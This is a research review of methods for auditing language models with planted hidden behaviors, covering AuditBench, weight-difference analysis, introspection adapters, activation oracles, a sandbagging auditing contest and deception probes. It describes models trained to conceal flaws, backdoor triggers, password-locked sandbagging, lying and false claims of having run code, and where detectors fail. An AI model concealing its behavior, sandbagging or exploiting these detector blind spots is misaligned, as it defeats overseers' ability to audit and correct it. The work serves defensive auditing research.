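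In document training, the target learns a behavior from descriptions of it. A language model wrote a story about researchers who discover the behavior in PRISM-4, along with about ten key facts, and a second model turned this material into 40,000 documents. The target was trained on these as plain text, not as conversations, and displays the behavior when its instructions identify it as PRISM-4. It has also learned many sentences that name the behavior.

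This difference affects how readily the models disclose their behaviors. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, a post about a weight-based auditing method, reports disclosure rates of 59% for document-trained models and 10.5% for transcript-trained ones before any concealment training.

The target is also trained to conceal its behavior. To produce the training data, an automated interrogator used direct questions, role play and tricks to try to make a model playing PRISM-4 reveal its behavior, and another model rewrote the revealing answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only raises the probability of the rewritten answers, while KTO also lowers the probability of the original ones. Both methods also train on 1,000 demonstrations of the hidden behavior so that the target does not lose it.

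The researchers trained the concealment as a separate adapter while keeping the first one fixed, and then added the two together:

final weights = original weights + behavior adapter + concealment adapter

An auditor who could separate the last two terms would have a model with the flaw but without the training to hide it.

### AuditBench's results by training method

The easiest targets were document-trained models with SFT concealment, where the investigator agent succeeded in 51.3% of its runs, averaged across tools. The hardest were transcript-trained models with KTO concealment, at 22.2%. On these, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than the agent that could only chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

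The best tool, scaffolded text completion, shows the same split. An auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 text openings for the target to continue. Runs with this tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on document-trained models with SFT concealment and 82.6% of the time on those with KTO. The tool's overall average was 58.0%, and the benchmark has equal numbers of models in its four configurations, so its average on transcript-trained models must have been about 31%. A builder who tested it only on document-trained models would have expected it to find more than 80% of hidden behaviors.

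The tool suits document-trained models because it prompts them in the format in which they learned about the flaw. It gives the target raw text, without the markers that separate a user's words from an assistant's, and the target continues the text as it would any document. In one of their simpler tests, Sheshadri and colleagues gave the target only the word "Dear". *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which repeats AuditBench's training procedure, includes part of a business letter to a customer named Rodriguez, who disputes an invoice for PRISM-4's writing services. A model trained on many such letters may write another one, which may mention the hidden behavior.

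Concealment training used conversations, so it may have had little effect on how the target continues a letter. The drop of only four points from SFT to KTO fits this explanation. A model trained on transcripts has no similar documents to reproduce.

The auxiliary model matters too. When agents had to write the openings themselves, two thirds of the runs where text completion was available never used it. Agents succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the document-trained behaviors that the scaffolded version found reliably.

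Training on transcripts can also leave traces that an auditor can find. The chat-only agent rarely found the uncritical praise for Anthropic researchers. Another tool makes the target write the user's messages. With SFT concealment, the agent using the scaffolded version of this tool found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one. The invented users often said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test. The transcript-trained model produced these users even though its transcript training had rewarded it only for predicting the assistant's words.

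The gap between documents and transcripts is mostly a difference in difficulty, since the team had development models of both kinds. KTO concealment was the held-out part. To show how it affected white-box tools, which read or change a model's internal activity, the table compares the average success rate with five of these tools to the chat-only agent's.

| Behavior training | SFT concealment | KTO concealment |
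|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | 6.7 points better | 3.5 points worse |
| Chat transcripts | About the same | 3.8 points worse |

The advantage on document-trained models disappeared when the concealment method changed. Part of this may be transfer loss, because the researchers had tuned the tools' strengths and thresholds on models with SFT concealment. KTO may also leave less for such tools to find, regardless of tuning. Repeating the tuning on some KTO models and testing on the others would distinguish these explanations.

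### Traces of a narrow training set

One reason why planted flaws may be unusually easy to find is that researchers often train them in with data about a single subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues investigated this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran a model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning, and compared its internal activity on the first five tokens:

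average difference at token j = average over all texts of (activity after fine-tuning − activity before)

They then translated this difference into words, and also added it to the model's activity while the model answered ordinary questions. One model they examined had acquired a preference for cats by training on another model's number sequences. Its words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers amplified the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model's response included a "cozy cat coffee".

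An investigator agent with these results and up to five exchanges with the models identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. With the results but no exchanges, it identified the aim for 82%. An agent with 50 exchanges but without the results did so for 39%. The agent with the results was much weaker on details, receiving a grade of at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models.

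Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can predict the documents better by representing "baking" on every input. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activity along the direction of the trace with the original model's. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the trace helps only on the narrow fine-tuning data.

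Adding 4,000 unrelated texts to the 40,000 training documents reduced the signal considerably. With 40,000 unrelated texts, no agent's average grade exceeded 2, the grade for finding only the general topic. The extra data also weakened the planted beliefs, especially in one small Llama model, which may explain part of the drop. The kind of broad fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot produced little or no signal.

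Half of each transcript set consists of ordinary conversations, while all 40,000 documents describe PRISM-4 and its behavior. AuditBench may have found document-trained models easier to audit partly because their training data is less diluted, in addition to its format and the descriptions it contains.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) can separate these influences because it keeps the behavior and trigger fixed while changing the insertion method. (A "model organism" is a model that researchers have given an unusual property to study.) It plants three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. Each quirk is added to the same small model in seven ways. Six use transcripts, synthetic documents or preference training (which uses pairs of better and worse answers), each with and without an equal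 amount of other data. The seventh includes the quirk in the model's regular preference training. The paper concludes that interpretability "strongly depends" on the training method.

Researchers disagree about how to build test models. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible without removing the planted property. *How to train your model organism* (2026) warns against adding chat data arbitrarily and favors preference training over imitation. It also recommends merging the fine-tuned model partway back toward the original. In some of its examples, two models show a planted behavior about equally often, but one has become much less fluent. A detector could recognize that model by its poor writing, and would then fail on flaws inserted by a method that preserves fluency.

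### The strongest direction in the weight change

Some tools compare the two models' weights directly. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* uses the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix of weight changes into simple parts ordered by strength:

weight change = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ …

Each part responds to one direction in the layer's input (v) and writes to one direction in its output (u), and σ is its strength. How far the first part dominates can be expressed as the stable rank:

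stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

A matrix whose parts have strengths of 10, 3 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.1, while one with ten equally strong parts has a stable rank of 10. In the AuditBench adapter that the post examines most closely, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2.

The post proposes that the strongest part of each adapter matrix holds the hidden behavior and the weaker parts hold the concealment training. The auditor therefore keeps only the strongest part of every matrix, adds it back to the original model and asks 15 general questions about unusual traits. GPT-5 reads the answers and makes ten guesses. When asked about its quirks, one model with its full adapter replied that it sometimes hedged too much. With the reduced adapter, it suggested that it might agree too readily with people who claimed certain professional affiliations. This was close to the model's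 actual quirk, which was praising Anthropic researchers.

The method found 85% to 98% of the behaviors in document-trained models but only 18% to 38% in transcript-trained ones. These figures are not directly comparable with AuditBench's, because Sheshadri and colleagues used a weaker investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and did not give it the original model.

The gap may have two causes. A direct question works best when the target can describe its behavior, which transcript-trained models could rarely do even before concealment training. Their weight changes were also less concentrated, so the first part may not separate the behavior from the concealment. According to the post, nobody has verified what each part contains.

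AuditBench's construction may also help the method. Each model has one planted behavior and a separately trained concealment adapter, so there are two distinct changes to separate. The post also reports a brief test on the model that Anthropic had trained to exploit 52 errors in a reward model, whose weight changes have much higher stable ranks. With only the strongest part of the weight changes, the agent found none of the errors and didn't mention reward models. With two parts it found three errors, and with three parts it again found three and also suspected a connection with reward models. This is a single small experiment, but it indicates that keeping one part is too little when a flaw is spread over many.

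*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents this method and another that needs only output probabilities. The second method compares how likely the fine-tuned model and a reference model are to produce each next token, then amplifies the differences, which makes words the fine-tuned model would seldom produce more likely to appear. It performed about as well as the weight-based method. The auditor doesn't always need the original model, because a model with safety instructions can serve as the reference.

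Other weight-based methods depend heavily on having the original model's weights. *Watch the Weights* (2025) flags suspicious inputs using the strongest directions of the weight change. On five models with backdoors, it detected the triggers perfectly when the original weights were available to subtract. Without the subtraction, detection was still perfect for two of the five models but no better than chance for one.

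### Finding the flaw or just the fine-tuning

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original reveals everything that fine-tuning changed, and the flaw may be only a small part of that. To address this, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026) trained a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which searches the weight changes for the trigger, ranked the trigger just as high in a control model. The method was therefore detecting what the model had learned to recognize, whether or not it caused harmful behavior.

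Petrowitsch and colleagues also compared methods based on weights, internal activity and output probabilities on the same backdoors. The methods based on activity and output probabilities depended on the backdoor leaving a trace in ordinary text, which some versions did not. No method worked on every version, but one kind of method sometimes detected versions that another missed. An auditor with access to both models therefore has reason to use several kinds of comparison.

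Kane, Jiao and colleagues take a different approach in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026). They train the target further on open examples of a behavior they suspect, while allowing only a small share of the adjustable weights to change. Their idea is that a model that already has the behavior in some situations needs less training to show it everywhere. They measure

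recovered share = behavior score after limited training / behavior score after full training

and compare it with the same measure for other models or other behaviors.

In the first experiment, five models misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten ways of pressing the models to reveal their behaviors failed to distinguish them from matched controls. Limited training on 450 examples did distinguish them, and usually worked best when 3% to 10% of the weights could change. It worked less well for a model that left tasks unfinished. The training barely taught this behavior to any model, including the one that already had it.

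Kane and colleagues then tested seven AuditBench models built with transcript training and KTO concealment. Other tools had added almost nothing on models built this way. The test used examples that were related to each model's hidden behavior but did not match it. For example, the examples for the model that is skeptical of AI regulation dismissed safety checks and argued for releasing powerful models quickly. All seven models learned the related behavior more readily than the base model did. The difference was clearest when 10% to 20% of the adapter's weights could change.

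But these seven were among the models that displayed their behaviors most clearly. The comparison model had also received no AuditBench training, so some of the difference could come from fine-tuning in general. A model with a different AuditBench behavior would be a stricter control. The technique also requires the auditor to already suspect the right subject. Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other tools in a realistic audit.

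The technique has an important advantage for more diffuse flaws because it doesn't look for the traces of a particular insertion method. Kane and colleagues also found a difference for two behaviors that nobody had deliberately planted: Gemma 3's tendency to express distress in long conversations, and a Qwen model's habit of claiming to have run code when it had not. With 5% of the adapter's weights adjustable, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code, and zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. Safety training may have made the last two harder to learn, which would exaggerate the contrast. This objection applies less to the Gemma comparison because its control behaviors, answering in Greek and constantly mentioning birds, were harmless. Gemma needed to change fewer weights to learn to express distress than to learn either control behavior.

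### Strong and weak versions of the same backdoor

Even a single insertion method can produce flaws of different strength. Yan, Mo and colleagues found in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) that the success of existing detectors depended heavily on how intensely the backdoor was trained in.

In TrojAI's two tests on weakly implanted backdoors, the best detectors' results varied widely in the language-model round, but most detectors lost little performance in the question-answering round. The weak question-answering backdoors were nevertheless far below the round's official standard, which required a model's trigger to score above 0.75 on a scale where 1.0 means it always produces the intended answer. Most of the weak ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6.

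Reese and colleagues reran every detector that teams had submitted to the question-answering round by March 2024. Detectors with a high AUC on strong backdoors did not consistently lose more AUC on weak ones. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the teams had not overfitted to strong backdoors. Detectors in the language-model round took longer to run, so the researchers reran only the one from each team that had scored best on strong backdoors. The results from that round therefore don't show how a typical submission would have done.

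The effect of a backdoor's strength is also easy to confuse with the effects of other training details. In TrojAI's linear-probe experiment, a probe's AUC tended to be higher when the trigger was more reliable, with a correlation of about 0.8 across all trojans. But the correlation was only 0.48 among trojans whose target phrase always came immediately after the trigger in training, and −0.20 among those whose phrase could come anywhere later. Much of the apparent effect of reliability therefore came from where the phrase appeared in the training data. The weak models in the two detector tests may also have differed from the official models in ways other than strength. A cleaner test would be to save copies of one model at several points while it learns a backdoor, and run the same detector on each.

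## Auditing tools tested on kinds of behavior they never saw

Some auditing tools learn to describe flaws from labeled examples. A new kind of behavior is a hard test for them, because the correct description may be unlike any in their training data.

### Adapters trained on a single kind of behavior

Goel and colleagues, whose adapter makes a fine-tuned model name its own hidden topic, call their method Diff Interpretation Tuning. Each training example consists of a fine-tuned model Mᵢ, a question qᵢ and the correct answer yᵢ. The researchers attach the same adapter A to every model and adjust it to minimize

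average over i of −log P(yᵢ | qᵢ), as computed by Mᵢ with A attached

The models' own weights stay fixed. The question is also the same every time, so the adapter can succeed on new models only if it learns to turn a change in weights into words.

A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the truth. On a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, answers for the 100 held-out topics averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 for the same question without it. The researchers also built test models in which the trigger was an invisible character instead of a numerical code. The adapter scored 4.66 when this character came at the start of the message and 4.58 when it could come anywhere. An adapter can name the topic without identifying the trigger, which may be why a new trigger made so little difference.

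The adapter was trained only on rank-1 LoRA fine-tunes, the most restricted kind, but it also did well on LoRA fine-tunes of higher rank. When fine-tuning could change every weight, the adapter's score dropped for the Qwen model but stayed high for a Gemma model of the same size.

The results were different for a new behavior. The researchers built 8,860 more models, each fine-tuned on 100 news stories that expand on one headline without containing it, and trained a second adapter to state the headline. They then swapped the two adapters.

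| Adapter trained on | Topics, Qwen | Headlines, Qwen | Topics, Gemma | Headlines, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| News headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

Each adapter was nearly useless on the other's models. Headlines are not much harder than topics for an adapter trained on headlines, so almost the entire drop comes from poor transfer. The news models also had a higher LoRA rank, but rank had not hurt the topic adapter's performance before. Unfamiliar wording can't explain the failure either, since each adapter was given the question it was trained on and another model converted its answer to the required format. Goel and colleagues attribute the failure to the small size and narrow range of the training data.

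The method also failed to identify triggers, a weakness unrelated to transfer. Adapters trained on thousands of examples to report the three-digit trigger code instead of the topic identified none of 100 held-out codes on any of five base models. Goel and colleagues suggest that naming a behavior is easier because the adapter only has to activate it, whereas naming a trigger requires running the model's recognition of it in reverse. They compare this to a program that prints "yes" only for an input with a certain cryptographic hash. It is easy to see that the program can print "yes", but extremely hard to find an input that makes it do so.

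### More kinds of behavior in training

To overcome this narrowness, Shenoy and colleagues built 682 flawed models in eight categories for their introspection adapters and added another training stage.

| Category | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 28 | Answers math questions correctly only with a password |
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Backdoors | 100 | Adds errors only when asked to fix spelling |
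| Obscured malign | 56 | Fosters unhealthy dependence, alongside harmless distracting habits |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Heuristics | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
| Benign roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |

For most categories, the researchers told the base model to act out a behavior, kept the answers that showed it, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on those answers. They also tried to remove cues that would make the behavior too easy for an adapter to guess, such as by rewriting answers that stated a heuristic and mixing in normal answers to prompts with the wrong trigger. In the rare-quirk models, only 6% to 15% of the training examples showed the behavior.

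The researchers then trained one adapter jointly on these models. At each step, they sampled several models and several questions for each, attached the adapter, and raised the probability of a correct first-person description, such as "I downplay fire risks to cause harm".

The additional stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training. The researchers set aside 10% of the behaviors, had the adapter describe the models with those behaviors, and had a language model grade each description from 1 to 10. They then paired descriptions so that the better one scored at least 7 and the worse one at least 2 points lower. Other pairs set the true description against descriptions of unrelated behaviors. This was meant to discourage plausible but made-up descriptions. DPO improved the adapter's reports on both familiar categories and AuditBench, with a larger gain on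 AuditBench.

To test whether training on more categories helps, the researchers trained adapters for Qwen3-14B on one, three, five or seven categories. For one, three and five, they used seven different combinations each, so that the results would depend less on which categories were chosen. On new behaviors from the training categories, the share of correct reports rose from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench, it rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five and then leveled off.

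The rise to 64.4% may overstate the benefit of training on more categories. In a related experiment, the researchers tested adapters trained on six categories on all eight. If they also tested every adapter here on all seven categories, an adapter trained on one category would have faced six held-out ones. Suppose an adapter is right 64.4% of the time on categories it was trained on and 13.2% of the time on others, regardless of how many it has seen. It would average 20.5% if trained on one category and 64.4% if trained on all seven. The whole rise could then come from training on more of the tested categories, with no improvement in accuracy on either trained or held-out ones.

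The AuditBench result does not have this problem because the test stayed outside the training categories, and it shows a real but small gain. However, AuditBench's content was not entirely new, since its behavior of encouraging emotional attachment closely resembles one of the obscured-malign behaviors, building unhealthy emotional ties with the user.

Adding examples within a category seems to matter less than adding categories. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, adapters trained on only 40% of the behaviors in each category did as well on AuditBench as adapters trained on all of them. With five training categories, the rate of correct reports on held-out behaviors from those categories rose with model size, from 37.7% for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for the one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size.

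### Answers borrowed from the training set

Adding a training category can also make results worse. Shenoy and colleagues trained Llama adapters without DPO on every combination of seven of the eight categories and tested them on AuditBench. The adapter trained without the benign roles reported correctly 40.5% of the time, while the seven trained with them averaged 25.6%. The researchers suspect that the 100 examples of helpful experts taught the adapters to expect harmless answers. However, the higher figure comes from a single adapter, and results also varied between training runs.

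If the explanation is right, an adapter's answer reflects both what it detects in the target and which answers were common in its training. This would also produce false positives. When the researchers attached an adapter to a model with none of the behaviors it had learned to report, it tended to report some of them anyway. The tendency was especially strong on the unmodified base model, where many of the reported behaviors came from the training set.

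An auditor could therefore receive a specific, fluent description of a flaw that does not exist. AuditBench hardly penalizes this because it has no clean models. The grading of the adapter's own reports is also generous. When the actual flaw is withholding information from people who might harm animals, the judge is instructed to accept a claim of constantly mentioning animal welfare as correct.

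One possible remedy is to ask about specific behaviors. The researchers trained another adapter partly on yes-or-no questions, including whether the target had a described behavior. It was over 90% accurate on such questions, but auditors can ask only about behaviors they have already thought of.

### The larger adapter on unfamiliar models

The main results come from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO. AuditBench's investigator agent succeeded in 59% of its runs with this adapter as a tool, and Shenoy and colleagues compare that with 53% for the next-best tool. But when Sheshadri and colleagues reran their experiments on the corrected models, the agent succeeded in 58.0% of its runs with scaffolded text completion. Each figure averages 896 runs and would have a standard error of about 1.6 points even if all the runs were independent, so a one-point lead means little. The comparison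 also appears to mix results from the original and corrected models. Until someone runs the adapter on the corrected models, the two tools are best regarded as tied.

It is also unclear how far AuditBench was held out. Shenoy and colleagues report that combining six categories gave the best overall performance, and they used that combination for most of their main results. They used seven categories for their sandbagging test because including sandbagging models in training improved the result. To the extent that AuditBench results influenced the choice of categories, its behaviors were development classes.

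The researchers also tried the adapter on nine models that answered encrypted requests for harmful information with encrypted answers, and otherwise behaved normally. A language model condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses. At least one guess was right in 57.8% of the runs, and the method succeeded at least once for seven of the nine models. The adapter's answers stated that the model would comply with harmful requests but never mentioned a cipher. The names of the ciphers had appeared only in users' messages, which the models had not learned to produce. Because the adapter tends to report behaviors from its training, these figures would be easier to interpret alongside how often it gives the same answer for models that refuse harmful requests.

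On the copy of Anthropic's model that exploits 52 errors in a reward model, the model reported 16 behaviors in answers to 100 general questions with the adapter, and two without it. The model had never practiced one of the 16 and had picked it up by generalizing. The adapter revealed this many even though it had learned to report only one behavior per model. But the answers never stated the underlying goal of pleasing the reward model, so an auditor would have had to infer it from the list of behaviors.

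An adapter is also less sensitive to behaviors that the base model already had when the adapter's training began. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviors. The adapter reported them in 22% and 26% of its answers when the researchers added them after training it, but in 8% and 10% when the base model had them throughout. The models never disclosed either behavior without an adapter, so the adapter still helps detect inherited flaws, but it works better for behaviors that fine-tuning introduces.

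### Activation oracles

Another approach is to train a separate model to interpret the target's internal activity. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built language models that receive this activity as input and answer questions about it. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activity vector v. At that position, the researchers add v to the oracle's own activity h, after scaling it to the same length:

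h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The oracle starts as a copy of the target's base model and is trained on three kinds of task: answering questions about the target's standing instructions ("What is the assistant's tone?"), answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after a passage. The full training set has about a million examples. All the activity in it comes from the base model, so the oracle is not trained on activity from any fine-tuned model, including one with a secret.

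The researchers then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. Twenty of these play a word game, giving hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads internal activity. The oracle's lead was smaller, 59% to 52%, on a model that follows encoded instructions without revealing them. On two of three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle also matched or beat the best method that uses only the target's text.

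Variety in training helped here too. The full training mixture did best in 10 of the 12 combinations of base model and test. The researchers also separated the effect of variety from that of quantity, which the experiment on introspection adapters did not do. An oracle trained on 400,000 examples of all three kinds of task did better on most tests than one trained on 400,000 examples of only two kinds. An oracle trained on the full million examples did better still.

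Some of these scores may reflect a shortcut that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the text that the target was reading and answers from that text alone. An auditor could get the same answer by reading the text. Karvonen and colleagues checked for this by teaching models invented facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favorite foods, and giving the oracle activity from a prompt that contained only a name. Accuracy for the open models was about 14%, up from about 5% for an untrained oracle. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the training mixture made no clear difference there.

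The low accuracy may be partly due to the target models. They answered more than 80% of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so their activity may not have clearly represented the facts. Determining how much of the shortfall comes from poor transfer would require an estimate of how well a tool trained on such facts would do.

Like introspection adapters, the oracles often give wrong answers without expressing doubt, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. An investigator agent can check these answers by questioning the target. In AuditBench, an agent with an oracle identified one document-trained model's skepticism about AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs, while an agent that could only chat identified it in one of 16. Neither the oracle nor any other tool based on internal activity helped the agent find the uncritical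 praise for Anthropic researchers.

### A contest to find underperforming models

Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest led by the UK AI Security Institute in which one team built models and another tried to identify those that sandbagged. The sandbagging models did badly unless the prompt contained a password, and doing well with the password proved that they still had the ability.

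The contest began with a trial round of five simple models. The builders had trained the two sandbagging models on answers from a model instructed to underperform. The auditors caught one by reading transcripts and became moderately suspicious of the other after trying to improve its performance with different prompts. They raised no false alarms.

For the final round, the builders changed the insertion method by training a large model to imitate the answers of a much smaller one, so that its mistakes looked like those of a truly weak model. They also gave some models distracting habits, such as using double negatives. The auditors had 160 person-hours for the first phase, when they could not train the models, and another 80 for the second, when they could. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

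| Model | What it did | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on a hacking exercise; double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Benign; switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign; double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The auditors were right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. The rules rewarded high confidence, so their percentages are probably exaggerated, but their ranking was still nearly the reverse of the correct one. Methods that had worked in the trial round failed against a new insertion method and new kinds of benign model. The contest had only five models and one team of auditors, so it can't measure how often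 this would happen.

The auditors also trained linear probes to detect deception, using short true and false statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest. Sandbagging on a test is quite different from these examples, but the probes still gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, and an analysis after the contest found that the scores fell when Cedar received its password. However, the probes did not detect Oak's sandbagging, and the double negatives triggered them in both Oak and Baobab. The auditors did not trust the probes enough to rely on them, so they missed the best evidence against Cedar.

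The most effective technique in the second phase was to fine-tune a model on one correct solution to a test problem and see how much its score improved. This exposed Cedar, but the auditors ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking exercise, where it later raised the score by 35 percentage points. A benign model's score can also rise, as Baobab's did by 10 points on science questions. The technique works best if the auditor has a solution to the right kind of problem. Training on other tasks also exposed Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but did not expose Oak.

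Shenoy and colleagues later attached an introspection adapter to Cedar and Oak. With the adapter, the models reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that do not sandbag. Sandbagging was one of the adapter's training categories, so this tested a new form of a familiar behavior. The answers mostly repeated the pattern of the training models, such as getting questions about current events wrong unless given a password, and did not describe what Cedar or Oak actually did.

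A single answer that reports sandbagging is weak evidence. If one model in ten sandbags, such an answer raises the probability that the model does so from 10% to only about 19%. Many answers from the same model would provide more evidence, but they are not independent. Shenoy and colleagues also warn that the adapter may have responded to some incidental similarity that Cedar and Oak share with its training models, and they had no benign models with the same base to rule this out.

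### Lie detectors on new kinds of lie

Deception probes have had broader tests than the one in the contest. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a small Gemma model and tested them on ten datasets of deceptive and honest answers. They gave the model the start of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the...", once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and trained the probe to tell from the model's activity which instruction it had been given. They left out the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe would detect the intention to deceive rather than whether the statement was true.

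A probe trained with a generic instruction had an average AUC of 0.689 over the ten datasets, ranging from 0.374 to 0.984. Probes trained on part of each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The lies that the generic probe missed were therefore easy to detect after training on examples from the same dataset, and most of its shortfall came from failing to transfer to new datasets. This comparison may somewhat overstate the transfer failure, because a probe trained on a dataset can also learn its incidental features, such as the wording of the prompts that encourage lying.

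Natarajan and colleagues then tried probes with more specific instructions, for 16 types of deception that included bluffing, concealment and white lies. When they chose the best of these probes for each dataset, the average AUC rose to 0.797. This is an upper bound, because they chose each probe by its score on that same dataset. In a fairer test, they used new scenarios where they knew the type of deception in advance. The matching probe beat the generic one for 12 of the 16 types, but it was among the three best probes for only eight. The best single probe averaged 0.721 across all ten datasets, and they had chosen it using samples from three of them.

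The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. A new reason for lying is therefore more like a new class of behavior, whereas a lie about a new subject is more like another instance of a known class.

An AUC of 0.374 means the probe usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. In one example from that dataset, the model had instructions to protect Boeing's reputation, and a customer asked whether the company had known about software problems in its 737 MAX aircraft. The generic probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect the probe flags truthful answers when the model's role calls for a lie.

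Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers by four open models, covers seven settings. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models follow an instruction to lie about simple facts. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned models to have a backdoor, so that they answer true-or-false questions wrongly only if the prompt begins with a trigger such as a man's first name, a time in the afternoon or a formal greeting.

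In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) used four other settings to test probes trained on 1,000 examples from a different dataset of direct lies. One type of probe reads the model's activity after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and a prewritten answer, "No". The researchers also trained such probes on half of each Liars' Bench setting and tested them on the other half. The table gives the AUCs for probes that read a Mistral model's activity about two thirds of the way through its layers.

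| Kind of lie | Trained on other lies | Trained on the same kind | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Choosing wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

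An ordinary probe, which reads the activity during the answer itself, did better on false identities, with an AUC of 0.84, but its AUC on denials of hazardous knowledge was only 0.13. An AUC this far below 0.5 means the probe's ranking was mostly backwards. Reversing every score would raise the AUC to 0.87, but an auditor without examples of this kind of lie would have no reason to do so. The effect was much weaker in a Gemma model, where the ordinary probe's AUC was 0.35.

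Moustafa and colleagues trained ordinary probes on fabrications, omissions or exaggerations alone, and on a mixture of all three. The mixture was not the best training data for any kind of lie, whereas more variety did help introspection adapters and activation oracles. A linear probe separates lies from honest answers along a single direction, and different kinds of lie may need conflicting directions. An adapter or an oracle can give a different answer for each kind. The probes also had far less training data.

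The reversed scores raise the question of what a probe learns when all the lies it is trained on are of one kind. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) examined this with eight probes from earlier work. They had three language models give a total of 8,916 answers to factual questions, both as ordinary assistants and in roles such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fit the role.

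In this collection, a probe could succeed just by recognizing the instruction to play a role. The researchers therefore also placed the true answers after the same instruction, as if the flat-earther had given them. Many of the probes then failed. To find out why, the researchers built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it:

- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt make a wrong answer more likely than the right one.
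- The role's beliefs: the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and the wrong answer has them while the right one does not.

All eight probes failed at least one test. Such a probe can do well on familiar lies, because lies are usually both unlikely outputs for a model trained to be honest and contrary to its instructions. But it will misjudge a lie that is neither. This could also explain the reversed scores for hazardous knowledge, since "I don't know how to do that" is a likely reply from a model with safety training and consistent with its instructions, even when it is false. Moustafa and colleagues instead suggest that the model represents this kind of lie in the opposite direction from a direct fabrication. Von Klinski and colleagues did not apply the three tests to those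 denials, so the tests have not settled which explanation is right.

Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflict with an instruction. It passed all three tests and was the best overall at separating true answers from false ones in the role-play data. They had included the conflicting answers to break the correlation between truth and compliance, so the compliance test was no longer new to this probe. Its performance on the role-play data is better evidence that it generalizes, because it was trained only on elementary facts and not on role-play characters such as flat-earthers or medieval physicians.

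## Anomaly detectors and anomalies of a new kind

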